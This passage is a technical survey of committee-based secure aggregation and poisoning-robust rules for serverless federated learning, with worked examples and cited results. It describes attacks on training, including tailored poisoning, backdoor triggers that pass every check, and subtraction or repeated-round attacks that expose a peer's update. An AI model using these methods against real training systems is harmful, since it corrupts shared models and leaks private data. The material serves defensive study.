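GISKARD contains the necessary arithmetic, although Touat and colleagues use it to pass partial counts between committees with known members. In the worked round, members 1 and 2 held the totals 27 and 51, which encode the sum 3 because 2×27 − 51 = 3. Suppose they each share their total with a new committee, using the lines 27 + 5*z* and 51 + 4*z*. The first new member receives 32 and 55 and computes 2×32 − 55 = 9. The second receives 37 and 59 and computes 15, and the third computes 21. These new shares lie on 3 + 6*z*, a different line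 with the same value at zero. An attacker who holds one old share and one new share learns nothing about the sum. In GISKARD, error correction also ensures that corrupt members pass on their true shares.

Full secrecy adds a lot of work to the protocol in the worked round, because the members have to cross-check the shares, test the votes and open the total, and each of these steps could need its own committee. None of the serverless systems described here does this. Hiding the seats would add little for a consortium of hospitals, whose members are few and publicly known. A simpler defence is a committee with more than twice as many members as an attacker could plausibly corrupt.

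### A new committee or the same one

Unlucky draws expose the same number of rounds on average whether the committee is permanent or redrawn each round, but redrawing protects better against an attacker who corrupts peers after the draw. To read 1,000 rounds from a permanent committee of 49, the attacker has to corrupt 25 members once, and not necessarily at the same time if members store their shares. With a new committee each round, the same 25 corruptions usually expose only one round. Rotation also spreads the work, since each of 1,000 peers would serve about 49 times over 1,000 rounds.

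An aggregation committee is easy to replace because it keeps no secrets from one round to the next. Its members publish the result, and the next committee starts with new shares. But drawing each committee takes time and gives corrupt peers another chance to interfere. The peers also need the new members' keys before they can send anything.

In GISKARD, by contrast, the peers agree on a seed once, build their committees from it and keep those committees until training ends. This avoids repeating the seed agreement and is consistent with the assumption of a static adversary. An adaptive adversary, however, would have the same committee members to target in every round.

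Letting each committee draw the next takes far fewer messages than having the whole network generate a random seed, because only the committee's members take part. But a corrupt committee can appoint corrupt successors, so one failure exposes every remaining round. Over 1,000 rounds, the expected number of exposed rounds is about 500 times higher than with independent draws. Drawing several committees from one seed, say for the next ten rounds, also saves messages and doesn't let committees appoint their successors, but an adaptive attacker can learn who the members are up to ten rounds in advance.

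### When members go offline

A peer that disconnects before sharing its update isn't counted. Once a peer has dealt out its shares, it can leave, because the committee no longer needs it. Franzese and colleagues note that any number of peers may drop out in this way, as long as the remaining peers satisfy the aggregation rule's assumptions.

The committee members have to agree on a list of peers whose updates they will include before they add any shares. Suppose C's shares reach only member 1 before the deadline. If member 1 includes C's share and the others leave C out, the four members announce totals of 27, 41, 60 and 79. The last three lie on a line and member 1's total doesn't, so member 1 appears to have cheated even though it was honest.

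Committee members who disconnect cause a bigger problem than other peers who do. Missing shares are easier to handle than false ones because everyone can see which are missing, but too many missing shares still prevent the committee from producing a result. Franzese and colleagues calculate how much larger the committee must be if some of its honest members drop out, again assuming that 10% of peers are corrupt.

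| Honest members who drop out | Committee for rules that only add shares | Committee for FLTrust |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46 | 121 |
| 5% | 53 | 157 |
| 10% | 60 | 218 |
| 15% | 69 | 326 |

For aggregation rules that only use addition, the largest permitted fraction of corrupt members is one half minus half the dropout rate. At 10% dropout, a committee of 60 may therefore contain up to 27 corrupt members. If three of the 33 honest members drop out, the remaining 30 can still recover the sum, which takes 28 shares.

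The committee sizes for FLTrust are larger than necessary. They correspond to lowering the permitted fraction of corrupt members from one third by two-thirds of the dropout rate, but lowering it by one third of the dropout rate would be enough. A committee of 157 has at most 47 corrupt members and at least 110 honest ones. If 11 honest members drop out, at least 99 remain, and opening a product takes only 2×47 + 1 = 95 shares. So 157 members are enough to handle 10% dropout, for which the table lists 218.

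Most rounds would survive much heavier losses. A committee of 60 has six corrupt members on average. Even if all six stay silent, 27 of the 54 honest members would have to disappear before the others fell short of 28 shares. The extra members guard against the rare case in which the draw picks unusually many corrupt members and honest members also drop out. This protection weakens if the dropouts aren't accidental, since an attacker who knows the members' addresses can force them offline by flooding them with traffic.

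Dropouts can also affect which model the peers accept. If a committee of 46 has 22 corrupt members and three honest ones drop out, the corrupt members outnumber the 21 honest ones left, and a peer that follows the majority would accept a false model. The peers can avoid this by waiting for *t* + 1 identical reports, here 23, because at least one of those must come from an honest member.

#### The least that must survive

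Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Decentralized Secure Aggregation with User Dropouts*, prove how many participants must stay connected for any serverless sum to work. In their model, everyone first broadcasts a masked update, and those still connected then broadcast a second message that lets the group remove the combined mask. The model assumes that at least *U* participants remain, that a curious participant may collude with up to *T* others, and that nobody sends false messages. The sum can be both recoverable and private only if *U* is greater than *T* + 1, so the survivors must outnumber the largest coalition.

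Shamir's scheme already meets this limit, because *t* + 1 survivors can recover the sum.

Traffic falls as more participants remain. For each number in the update, the second message must contain at least 1/(*U* − *T* − 1) numbers, where *U* is the number of participants who remain and *T* is the number of others each may collude with. If *U* is 60 and *T* is 10, that is 1/49, or about 20,400 numbers for a million parameters. If only 12 participants remain, the second message is as long as the update itself, and with 11 the task is impossible. The total number of participants does not affect this minimum. The formula excludes the communication needed to distribute the matching keys on which the masks depend.

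### Stopping with an error or finishing regardless

Some MPC protocols are *secure with abort*. If someone misbehaves, the honest parties notice and stop, and nobody accepts a wrong result. Others provide *guaranteed output delivery*, so the honest parties always get the result. This requires an honest majority and a rule for every kind of missing or invalid message.

The proof by Franzese and colleagues does not establish this. If a corrupt peer shares an invalid vote, their simulator aborts, so a single peer out of a thousand could halt the round without being on the committee. Touat and colleagues aim for guaranteed output, so GISKARD replaces missing and invalid values with zero, and does the same with any malformed noise that committee members contribute for differential privacy.

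Aborting a round is tolerable if it exposes the culprit, because the group can then expel that peer. A group with 100 corrupt peers would lose at most 100 rounds this way.

An abort can also leak information or bias the training. Corrupt members who see the total before the honest ones do can stop every round whose outcome they dislike. If the peers repeat a round with the same updates but without one peer, the difference between the two totals is that peer's update. In the worked round, the total was 3, so if the peers repeated it without A and got 2, everyone who had seen both totals would know that A had voted 1. Retraining before the repeat helps only partly, because the same data and starting model tend to produce a similar update. The committee should therefore settle who takes part and finish all its checks before it opens any total.

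### Messages without a deadline

All of this assumes that members can set a deadline and treat anyone who misses it as absent. In an *asynchronous* network, messages arrive eventually but may take any amount of time, so a missed deadline doesn't show whether a member is slow or corrupt.

If a committee of *m* members, up to *t* of them corrupt, waits for everyone, one corrupt member can block it forever, so it has to continue once *m* − *t* members have answered. The *t* missing members may all be honest, while *t* of those who answered may be corrupt. That leaves *m* − 2*t* honest answers, which outnumber the corrupt ones only if *m* is greater than 3*t*. With 10% corrupt peers, this requirement alone raises the required committee size from 49 to 124.

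Agreeing on whose updates to include is much harder when there is no upper limit on message delays. Fischer, Lynch and Paterson proved in 1985 that no deterministic protocol can guarantee agreement in such a network if even one party may crash. Randomised protocols can reach agreement, but they need more messages.

*Privacy-Preserving Federated Averaging with Byzantine Aggregators in Asynchronous Networks* (Del Pozzo, Desreumaux and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that doesn't need this agreement. A fixed group of aggregators replaces the server, and fewer than a third of them may be malicious. The clients, which are the participants who train, may crash but otherwise follow the protocol.

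#### Clusters and shared masks

In every round, a public hash of the round number sorts the clients into equal clusters, one for each aggregator. The aggregator acts as its cluster's *coordinator*. Everybody can compute the assignment, so they don't need to exchange messages to agree on it. Each client masks its update with a long vector computed from a short secret. It splits the secret into shares, encrypts one for each aggregator, and sends the masked update and the encrypted shares to its coordinator.

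The coordinator picks a fixed number of clients from its cluster and forwards their encrypted shares. Each aggregator adds up the shares it receives and returns the total. The coordinator uses these totals to recover the sum of the secrets, then computes the combined mask and subtracts it from the sum of the masked updates. The aggregators then exchange their cluster sums, and each averages the sums once enough have arrived.

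The aggregators can end a round with different models because they may not wait for the same clusters. Each therefore collects signatures from the others to certify that it computed its model from genuine updates. The new clusters in the next round mix the models again. They also limit what a malicious coordinator can do, because a client whose update it ignores will probably have an honest coordinator in that round.

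Separate clusters prevent anyone from comparing two sums that differ by one client. A malicious coordinator could still try to create such a pair by requesting two sums for its own cluster. Suppose there are ten aggregators, three of them malicious. Recovering a sum requires seven shares, so at least four must come from honest aggregators. Each honest aggregator helps recover only one sum per cluster, so the coordinator can't get both sums, because that would require eight honest aggregators and there are only seven.

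The round number is predictable, so anyone can compute the clusters for every future round. This does little harm here, since no coordinator can read an update by itself. But if peers drew their whole committee this way, an attacker could work out years in advance which peers to corrupt.

#### Slow clients

A coordinator that accepts the first updates to arrive will favour clients with fast connections. Del Pozzo and colleagues instead have the coordinator wait for as many clients as it can safely expect, then choose those it has included least often. Each client notifies all the aggregators after sending its update, and the aggregators exchange lists of these notices so that a coordinator knows which updates are certain to arrive. The aggregators also count how often each coordinator has included each client, and refuse to help a coordinator whose choices are too uneven.

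In one simulation with 1,500 clients and a single honest aggregator, fair inclusion raised accuracy from about 50% to 98%. The fast half of the clients had only the handwritten digits 0 to 4 and the slow half had 5 to 9, so without fair inclusion the model learned only half the digits. When the slow clients held 90% of the data, fair inclusion cut the number of rounds needed to reach 95% accuracy from 158 to 24. When they held only 10%, it slightly slowed training, since the fast clients already provided a representative sample.

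However, the system aims to include only the fastest *n*ᶜ − 2*t*ᶜ of the *n*ᶜ clients equally, where *t*ᶜ is the maximum number that may crash. With 1,000 clients and up to 249 crashes, that is 502 clients. The formal problem statement also assumes that any group of this size would lead to the same best model, which isn't true if slow clients have data that nobody else has.

A peer-to-peer network could use the clusters and the fair selection, but it would first have to draw the aggregators from its peers. It would also have to drop the assumption that clients are honest, because in this system a client can submit any update.

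## Limiting poisoned updates that nobody can read

A committee can confirm that every vote is a 0 or a 1, but it can't tell whether the vote is honest. Robust rules such as Multi-Krum find poisoned updates by comparing peers' updates, but committee members hold only shares of each update, and a share of an extreme update looks as random as a share of an ordinary one.

Some systems reveal comparisons between updates but not the updates themselves. In *Private Aggregation for Byzantine-Resilient Heterogeneous Federated Learning* (Egger and Bitar, 2025), the peers secret-share their updates with each other and use the shares to compute the squared distance between every pair. A server reconstructs the distances and uses them to find outliers. The server never receives an update, but the distances reveal which hospitals' updates resemble each other. The scheme also assumes that the server doesn't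 collude with any peer, which can't be assumed of a committee whose members also train. A member who knew the distances could use its own update and its accomplices' as reference points to locate everyone else's.

In the serverless systems, each peer compares its own update with a public reference rather than with other peers' updates. The committee checks the form of the results and combines them.

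### A definition of robustness

Touat and colleagues judge aggregation rules by a standard called (*f*, *κ*)-robustness. Take any group of *n* − *f* peers. Let *m* be the mean of their updates and *σ*² the average squared distance of those updates from *m*. A rule *F* is (*f*, *κ*)-robust if

‖*F*(*x*₁, …, *x*ₙ) − *m*‖² ≤ *κσ*²

whatever the other *f* peers submit. The double bars stand for the length of a vector. The condition has to hold for every group of *n* − *f* peers, because nobody knows which ones are honest.

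A plain average fails this test for any *κ*. Suppose four honest peers hold 1.2, 2.5, 3.1 and 4.4 for some parameter, so *m* is 2.8 and *σ*² is 1.325. If a fifth peer submits 1,000, the average is about 202, and *κ* would have to be about 30,000 to allow such an error. If it submits a million, *κ* would have to be far larger still. The median of the five numbers is 3.1 in both cases, 0.3 from the honest mean.

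The permitted error grows with the disagreement among honest peers. If they all submit the same update, the result must match it exactly. If their data differ a lot, their updates do too, and an aggregation rule can meet the definition even when its result is far from the mean of the honest updates.

### Checking the form instead of the computation

In the protocol of Franzese and colleagues, checking the form of a preprocessed update is enough if the preprocessing is computationally surjective, meaning that a fast algorithm can find, for any permitted result *v*, an update *u* that produces it. The algorithm must be fast because the simulator in the security proof uses it to find an update to give the trusted helper.

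Not all preprocessing has this property. If peers had to submit each number along with its square, an update could produce (3, 9) but not (3, 10). The committee would need more than a check that it had received two numbers, so the peer would have to prove that the second was the square of the first. Franzese and colleagues therefore adapted three existing rules so that the committee would only need to check the form of each submission.

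#### Votes on the sign

RSA, in which peers vote to raise or lower each parameter, needed very little change. Checking that each vote is 0 or 1 is enough, because any list of such votes could be genuine. A peer could produce any list by submitting a model whose parameters are one unit above the shared ones where the list has a 1 and one unit below where it has a 0.

No peer can move a parameter by more than one step of size *ηλ*, but a group of corrupt peers can still change the outcome of close votes. With 10 corrupt peers out of 50, the 40 honest ones might split 24 to 16 in favour of raising a parameter. If all 10 corrupt peers voted against, the result would be 26 to 24 against. The damage is a small step in the wrong direction, which later rounds may correct.

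The votes discard the size of each change. A peer whose data imply a large correction has no more influence than one whose data imply almost none, so RSA takes many more rounds than the other two rules. Its original guarantee is also for convex problems, in which every local minimum is a global one, so it does not cover training a neural network. Touat and colleagues list RSA among the rules that lack an analysis under (*f*, *κ*)-robustness.

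#### Clipping to a box

Centred clipping limits the length of each update and then averages the results. The original rule shrinks any update longer than a limit *τ* to length *τ* and keeps its direction, so the permitted updates fill a ball of radius *τ*. Peers submit momentum, a running average of their recent gradients, to protect against attackers who coordinate small pushes over many rounds.

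To check that a hidden update lies in the ball, the committee would need to square and add secret numbers and compare the total with the limit. Franzese and colleagues replaced the ball with a box, so each peer clips every number in its update separately to the range from −*τ* to *τ*. With *τ* equal to 1, the update (3, 4) becomes (0.6, 0.8) with the ball and (1, 1) with the box.

The committee can easily check that an update lies inside a box if peers write each number's position in the box in binary. Each peer scales and rounds every number to 32 bits and shares the bits separately. Every combination of 32 bits stands for a position inside the box, so the committee only has to run the same bit check as for RSA. It then counts the ones in each binary place, and the peers rebuild the total from the counts. For example, the three-bit numbers 5, 3 and 6 are 101, 011 and 110. Each place contains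 two ones, so the total is 2×4 + 2×2 + 2×1 = 14.

Karimireddy and colleagues' proof that centred clipping is robust does not cover clipping to a box. The proof holds for a family of ways to measure length, but that family excludes the one that gives a box. Franzese and colleagues acknowledge this in a footnote and rely on experiments instead.

The loss could matter because a corner of the box lies *τ* times the square root of *d* from the centre. With a million parameters, a malicious peer can submit an update 1,000 times as long as the ball would allow. Dividing *τ* by 1,000 would restore the old limit on length, but it would also clip most honest numbers to plus or minus the new *τ*, so the aggregate would reflect little more than their signs.

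Clipping updates to a fixed ball or box and then averaging them also can't be (*f*, *κ*)-robust. If all honest updates are equal, the definition allows no error, but one corrupt peer can still shift the average slightly. Clipping does keep that shift below a known size, whereas a plain average has no such limit.

#### A public reference update

FLTrust needs a small set of clean training data to compute a reference update *g*₀. It scales every peer's update to the same length and gives each one a *trust score*. The score is the cosine of the update's angle to *g*₀, or zero if the angle is more than 90 degrees. FLTrust then averages the scaled updates, weighted by their scores. An update pointing the same way as *g*₀ gets full weight, and one at 60 degrees gets half.

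In the original design, a server holds the reference data. Franzese and colleagues make the data public so that every peer can compute *g*₀. All peers then rotate their updates in the same way, so that *g*₀ points along the first axis. An update's trust score is then its first number. A peer may submit any vector of length 1 whose first number isn't negative, and rotating any such vector back gives an update that could have produced it. A peer whose update points away from *g*₀ submits a vector that starts with zero and so gets no weight.

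The committee checks the bits, signs and length of each vector, then multiplies the vector by the vector's first number. Because this step multiplies secret values together, FLTrust needs the larger committee of 121.

The length check requires the squared length to equal a fixed constant exactly, but rounding usually makes an honest peer's vector slightly too long or too short. For example, a unit vector at 45 degrees, rounded to three decimals, is (0.707, 0.707), which has a squared length of 0.999698 instead of 1. The published description of the protocol does not explain how such a vector would pass.

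Making the reference data public also helps attackers, because anyone can then compute *g*₀ and choose their own trust score. A malicious peer can submit a vector at 45 degrees to *g*₀, with equal components in the trusted direction and a harmful one. Its score would be about 0.71, which may well be higher than the scores of honest peers with unusual data. The peers also have to find suitable public data, and hospitals can rarely publish patient records.

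### What the 2023 tests showed

Franzese and colleagues trained image classifiers with 50 peers, 10 of them malicious, and tried four attacks. One flips the signs of updates, and another flips the labels of training examples. In *inner-product manipulation*, the malicious peers submit updates that point against the honest average. In *A Little Is Enough* (ALIE), they shift each number in an update by an amount small enough to pass as ordinary variation. For centred clipping, Franzese and colleagues report each model's highest accuracy, in per cent.

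| Data | No attack | Signs flipped | Labels flipped | Inner-product manipulation | ALIE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EMNIST (handwritten letters), evenly spread | 91.7 | 91.1 | 90.8 | 91.2 | 91.4 |
| EMNIST, unevenly spread | 91.7 | 91.1 | 90.9 | 91.2 | 87.2 |
| CIFAR-100 (photographs in 100 classes), evenly spread | 48.0 | 33.8 | 44.9 | 45.6 | 32.8 |

The attacks hardly affected the model's accuracy on EMNIST letters when the data were evenly spread. On CIFAR-100, the worst attack reduced the model's accuracy by almost a third. Of the three rules compared on EMNIST, clipping reached the highest accuracy and RSA took the longest to converge.

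These results are weak evidence for box clipping. It is unclear whether the accuracies in the table come from the box or the ball, though the two performed similarly in a separate experiment. The table also gives only peak accuracy, so any later collapse wouldn't show. Finally, 20% of the peers were malicious, whereas the theory behind centred clipping allows at most 15%.

The limit may have had little effect, because *τ* is listed as 1,000 for these runs and gradients in networks of this kind are usually much shorter. None of the four attacks needs oversized updates, and some do limited harm even to a plain average. If 40 honest peers submit roughly the same update *g* and 10 submit −*g*, the average is 0.6*g*, so training still moves in the right direction, but more slowly. Franzese and colleagues don't report the accuracy of a plain average under the same attacks, so it isn't clear how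 much of the accuracy was due to clipping.

They ran these experiments in ordinary machine-learning software, separately from the cryptography. In one, they tested whether rounding weakens clipping. With 10 of 20 peers malicious, more than the cryptography could tolerate, ALIE did no more damage to the rounded version than to the original.

### A median found by counting

In GISKARD, peers find the median by answering a series of yes-or-no questions, which avoids the resource-intensive sorting that a median normally requires. For each parameter, every peer compares its own value with a publicly announced number, the *pivot*, and answers 1 if the value is at or below the pivot and 0 otherwise. Committees check that each answer is 0 or 1 and add them up. If more than half of the peers answered 1, the median is at or below the pivot; otherwise, it is above. The next pivot is the midpoint of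 the remaining range.

In this example, the four honest peers have the same values as before, 1.2, 2.5, 3.1 and 4.4, and the fifth peer, E, is corrupt. The search starts with the range from −8 to 8 and stops when the range is 1 wide. It moves down only if at least three of the five peers answer 1.

| Pivot | Honest peers answering 1 | Total if E answers 0 | Total if E answers 1 | Remaining range |
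|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 to 8 |
| 4 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 0 to 4 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 to 4 |
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 to 4 or 2 to 3 |

E's answer matters only in the last step. The result is the midpoint of the final range, so E can choose between 3.5 and 2.5. E can't do more damage by claiming a value of a million, because it never submits a value. Each answer must be 0 or 1, and the committee replaces anything else with 0, so E can change each total by at most one.

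E could also contradict itself by answering that its value is above 4 and then that it is below 2. The protocol doesn't check for such contradictions, and it doesn't need to, because the proof by Touat and colleagues relies only on the limit for each question. No matter how the *f* corrupt peers answer, the result is never further than half the final range from the interval between two honest values, which are 2.5 and 3.1 in the example.

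#### The error bound

For a single parameter, the distance between the result and the honest mean is at most

√*κ*₀ × *σ* + *q*/2, where *κ*₀ = (*n* − *f*)/(⌈*n*/2⌉ − *f*)

Here *σ* is the standard deviation of the honest values, *q* is the width at which the search stops, and the half-brackets mean rounding up.

Ignoring the rounding term *q*/2, suppose the result lies a distance *e* above the honest mean. At least ⌈*n*/2⌉ − *f* honest values are at least as high as the result, so each of them is at least *e* from the mean. The squared deviations of all the honest values sum to (*n* − *f*)*σ*², and those at or above the result contribute at least (⌈*n*/2⌉ − *f*)*e*² of that. Dividing by ⌈*n*/2⌉ − *f* gives *e*² ≤ *κ*₀*σ*². The same reasoning works if the result is below the mean.

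If 25 of 100 peers are corrupt, *κ*₀ is 3, so the result can be up to 1.73 standard deviations from the honest mean. If 45 are corrupt, the result can be up to 3.3 standard deviations away. The rounding term is easy to reduce because each extra question halves *q*. Narrowing a range of width 2 to less than 0.001 takes 11 questions, which the peers answer for all parameters in parallel.

Even with no corrupt peers, *κ*₀ is 2. The median can differ from the mean because the honest values are skewed. If 30 of 75 peers have images of a rare class and their updates raise a parameter by 5, while the other 45 updates leave it unchanged, the mean change is 2 but the median is 0, so the 30 peers have no effect on the parameter.

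### Collapse on uneven data

Touat and colleagues tested the counting median with 100 peers, 25 of them malicious, which is just over the limit for GISKARD's cryptography. They ran the tests without encryption and gave the attackers more power than they would have in the real protocol. The attackers knew every honest update and tuned their attack to push the result as far as possible from the honest mean.

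The number *α* controls how evenly the classes are spread among the peers. At *α* = 100, all peers have nearly the same mix. At *α* = 0.1, for 49% of the peers in the handwritten-digit test (MNIST), at least three-quarters of their images show a single digit. The table shows the peak accuracy, in per cent, under Fall of Empires, the inner-product attack from the 2023 tests. CAF is a rule that filters out suspicious updates.

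| Data | *α* | GISKARD's median | Trimmed mean | CAF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 100 | 97 | 97 | 99 |
| MNIST | 1 | 96 | 97 | 99 |
| MNIST | 0.1 | 18 | 47 | 97 |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 100 | 77 | 78 | 82 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 1 | 71 | 71 | 78 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.1 | 15 | 33 | 74 |
| CIFAR-10 (photographs in ten classes) | 100 | 57 | 48 | 70 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1 | 21 | 26 | 59 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.1 | 11 | 11 | 29 |

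Random guessing would score 10% on any of these tasks, so the median's accuracy is close to chance wherever *α* is 0.1. The lopsided-vote example suggests that when each digit matters to only a few peers, the median tends to ignore them, and malicious peers need to change few answers to alter the result. Under ALIE, the median did much better on MNIST, reaching 84% at *α* = 0.1 and beating the trimmed mean.

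Touat and colleagues' conclusion that GISKARD remains competitive when the data are moderately uneven holds for the two easier tasks but not for CIFAR-10, where GISKARD reached only 21% at *α* = 1, compared with 59% for CAF. Hospitals with different specialities might well have data at least this uneven.

#### Why not use the better rule?

CAF finds the directions in which the updates vary most and reduces the weight of updates that lie far out in those directions, and it must repeat this several times. Under MPC, each pass would multiply secret updates by secret weights, estimate the main direction of variation and adjust the weights with further nonlinear steps. Touat and colleagues judge this too resource-intensive, although committees could split up the sums that CAF needs.

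Other strong rules take a lot of computation for different reasons. Krum has to select among distances, and computing the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the updates, requires repeated division by secret distances. SMEA searches every possible set of *f* peers to exclude, which means about 2 × 10²³ sets when 25 of 100 peers are corrupt.

Egger and Bitar use a less drastic remedy for uneven data, *nearest-neighbour mixing*, before applying a rule such as Krum. It replaces each update with the sum of the *n* − *f* updates nearest to it, including itself. The mixed updates differ much less from each other than the originals, so outliers are easier to recognise. If the rule that follows has robustness *κ*, the combination has robustness 8*f*(*κ* + 1)/(*n* − *f*). This falls to zero as the number of corrupt peers does, whereas GISKARD's *κ*₀ never falls below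 2. In Egger and Bitar's tests with flipped labels, mixing considerably improved accuracy on uneven data. But finding the nearest neighbours requires all the pairwise distances, which the scheme reveals to its server.

### Proving that an update is short

Systems that keep a server and add up hidden updates usually limit poisoning more simply, by having each peer prove that its update is no longer than a public limit *B*. *Armadillo* (Ma, Karthikeyan and Guo, 2025) does this for a single semi-honest server. Peers encrypt their updates, and a small committee helps decrypt only the sum. If a peer submits an invalid proof or false shares, the server drops its update and still finishes the round.

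The proof uses Lagrange's theorem that every non-negative whole number is the sum of four squares. If an update's squared length is at most *B*², the peer can find four whole numbers whose squares add up to the difference between *B*² and the squared length. With *B* = 5, the update (3, 2) has a squared length of 13, and the remaining 12 is 3² + 1² + 1² + 1². The peer proves in zero knowledge that all six squares add up to 25. If an update is too long, the difference is negative, and squares can't add up to a negative number.

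In modular arithmetic, though, a cheating peer could pass with an update that is too long. For example, the update (9, 3) has a squared length of 90, and adding 6² gives 126, which is 25 modulo 101. Armadillo therefore requires a second proof that none of the numbers is large enough for the total to exceed the modulus. Because the real modulus is far larger than *B*², this second proof can be approximate and so takes little computation.

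A serverless committee could use this technique too. Each peer would share the four extra numbers, and the committee would check the sum of squares. Centred clipping could then use a ball again, which is the version with a robustness proof. The check could also solve FLTrust's rounding problem by allowing vectors slightly shorter than 1, since a shorter vector only reduces its owner's influence. The committee would have to check more products, and the modulus would have to be large enough to rule out wrapping.

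Under the guarantee as Ma and colleagues define it, malicious peers can still misreport their inputs, as long as the inputs stay within the permitted range. How much harm that allows depends on the attack. Choi, Rachuri and colleagues (2025), in *SLVR*, tested several such checks with 100 peers, 10 of them malicious. On CIFAR-10, every check kept accuracy between 77% and 80% against random noise, flipped labels and flipped signs. They then designed an attack for each check by searching for the most damaging updates that would still pass. Accuracy after 500 rounds, in per cent, was as follows:

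| Check | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | SVHN (house numbers) | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length, with a limit based on the median length | 88.3 | 70.9 | 19.8 | 21.8 |
| Length, with a limit based on public data | 45.4 | 58.3 | 18.9 | 12.2 |
| Distance from a public reference update | 96.5 | 79.8 | 30.8 | 29.1 |
| Angle to the previous round's update | 86.3 | 71.4 | 43.1 | 22.1 |
| SLVR | 97.4 | 83.0 | 83.6 | 73.3 |

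Once the attacker adapted, it made the CIFAR-10 model close to useless despite the checks that had looked adequate against standard attacks. This is another reason to be cautious about the 2023 results, since none of those four attacks was tailored to the rule it was tested against.

### Testing updates on other peers' data

SLVR tests how each update affects the model's accuracy. Every peer secret-shares some of its training examples with a group of computing parties, which could be a committee of peers. For each update, the parties draw 2*f* + 1 peers as checkers. Under MPC, they measure the change in accuracy on each checker's examples and combine the results into a score. They drop the lowest-scoring updates, in a share equal to the assumed share of corrupt peers, and also apply a length limit. The scores stay secret, so nobody learns which updates were dropped.

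Malicious checkers can submit misleading examples. In the tests, Choi and colleagues instead let them directly assign the best possible score to malicious updates and the worst to honest ones. The results in the table include this advantage. With 20% malicious peers, accuracy on CIFAR-10 was still 72% after 1,000 rounds.

Malicious checkers can sometimes distort an update's score in SLVR, even though drawing 2*f* + 1 checkers ensures an honest majority. SLVR removes only *f*/2 scores from each end and averages the rest. With 10 malicious peers out of 100, there is about a 0.5% chance that an update's 21 checkers include six or more malicious ones, in which case at least one false score can survive the trimming. Using the median would fix this, because a median needs only an honest majority, and it would add little computation because the protocol already sorts the scores.

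Using the peers' own data also lets the check adapt when those data change. In another test, 100 peers began with MNIST digits, and groups of 20 later switched to photographed house numbers. The checks with limits based on public MNIST data rejected every update from the peers that had switched, because those updates were too large. SLVR learned both kinds of digit, but Choi and colleagues had turned off its limit on update length for this test. That limit helps protect the early rounds, when accuracy is a less reliable guide.

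The checks require far more computation than counting votes, because the committee has to run each updated model on hidden images. For 20 peers and ResNet-18, a common image classifier, the accuracy check took about seven minutes on a simulated local network and 58 minutes on a simulated long-distance one. The test used only three computing parties, all semi-honest, and ten validation examples per peer. A committee of dozens that had to withstand malicious members would take much longer.

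SLVR also makes a committee failure more harmful, because if enough members collude, they can read some of the training examples directly instead of only the updates.

### Harmful updates that pass every check

A backdoor can get past all of these defences. The attacker trains on its own data and on mislabelled images that carry a trigger, such as a small sticker. The update can have an ordinary length, and it may score well because SLVR's checkers have no reason to hold images with the trigger. Choi and colleagues point out that malicious checkers could supply such images to raise the scores of backdoored updates.

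The accuracy figures above don't reflect this risk because they all measure the model's overall performance. A model with a working backdoor could have scored as well as a clean one.

The error bounds still allow poisoning. With 25 of 100 peers corrupt, GISKARD's median may differ from the honest mean by up to 1.73 standard deviations on each parameter. Corrupt peers may not be able to reach that limit on all of them, but they can push in the same direction for a thousand rounds. RSA has the same weakness, since corrupt peers can decide the close votes in every round.

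Honest mistakes can pass too. A hospital that miscodes a diagnosis but trains faithfully on its records submits a valid update. If most hospitals miscode it the same way, a robust aggregation rule will favour their updates over those of the few that code it correctly.

Stricter limits leave less room for poisoning, but they also exclude more honest peers with unusual data. When SLVR assumes that a tenth of the peers are corrupt, it drops the lowest-scoring tenth of the updates, even in rounds when nobody cheats. In those rounds, it may drop the update of a hospital whose patients differ from everyone else's.

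## What the committee hides and what the result still reveals

The committee checks the updates without reading them, but it does reveal their aggregate, which every peer receives in every round. Franzese and colleagues therefore guarantee only that no peer learns anything about another peer's update beyond what the aggregate implies. Even if every committee member behaves perfectly, a peer may be able to use the published aggregates to work out someone else's update or find out whose records went into the model.

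### What the guarantee is worth

Individual shares reveal nothing about the updates. *PVBRF-ID* (2026) describes a system in which oilfield sites train an intrusion detector together and split their updates between two servers. An attacker who could read the updates estimated each site's mix of attack types with a correlation of 0.81 to the true mix, and its top three guesses included the most common type 70% of the time. With only one server's shares, the correlation was zero and the top three guesses included the most common type 20% of the time, no better than chance. With both servers' shares, the attacker did as well as with readable updates. A committee gives the same protection as long as no more than *t* members collude.

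How much the opened result reveals about individual updates depends on the aggregation rule. Krum returns the update closest to the others, so even a committee that ran Krum flawlessly would publish one peer's complete update. *DIST-FL* (2026) describes an attack by a malicious server that has to run Krum inside protected hardware but can choose which updates to feed in. The server runs Krum on all 50 updates, then runs it again with one left out. If the result changes, the omitted update was the one Krum had chosen, and the new result is another client's update. By repeating this, the server can learn them all.

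Averages and vote counts mix everyone's contributions, so they imply much less about any one peer. They still leak in some situations.

### When all but one peer collude

Mehmood and colleagues guarantee that a coalition within the threshold learns nothing about the honest peers' updates beyond their sum. The coalition finds that sum by subtracting its own updates from the total. If only one honest peer is left, the sum is that peer's update.

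In the worked round, the total was 3. If A, B, D and E tell each other their votes of 1, 1, 1 and 0, they can subtract the sum from the total and learn that C voted 0. They can do this without C's shares and without breaking any rule, so no check can detect it. Four corrupt peers out of five would control the committee anyway, but the subtraction would also work if an honest outsider had counted the votes.

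The counting median leaks in the same way, one question at a time. In the earlier example, the peers answered questions about the pivots 0, 4, 2 and 3. If the committees published exact counts and four of the peers pooled their answers, they could work out that the peer holding 3.1 had answered 0, 1, 0 and 0, and therefore that its value lies between 3 and 4.

If 100 of 1,000 peers collude, they learn only the sum of the 900 honest peers' updates. But some parameters depend on very few peers' data. In a language model, a word's entry in the input table normally changes only if the word appears in the training batch. If only one hospital's notes mention a rare drug, the average for that drug's entry is the hospital's update multiplied by the hospital's weight, and any peer can read it without colluding.

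### When participants come and go

Repeating a round without one peer exposes that peer's update. For averages, *DIST-FL* gives the formula

*u*ⱼ = *k* × *G*₁ − (*k* − 1) × *G*₂

where *G*₁ is the average of all *k* updates and *G*₂ the average without peer *j*'s. For the values 7, 5 and 4, the averages with and without the last are 16/3 and 6, and 3 × 16/3 − 2 × 6 = 4.

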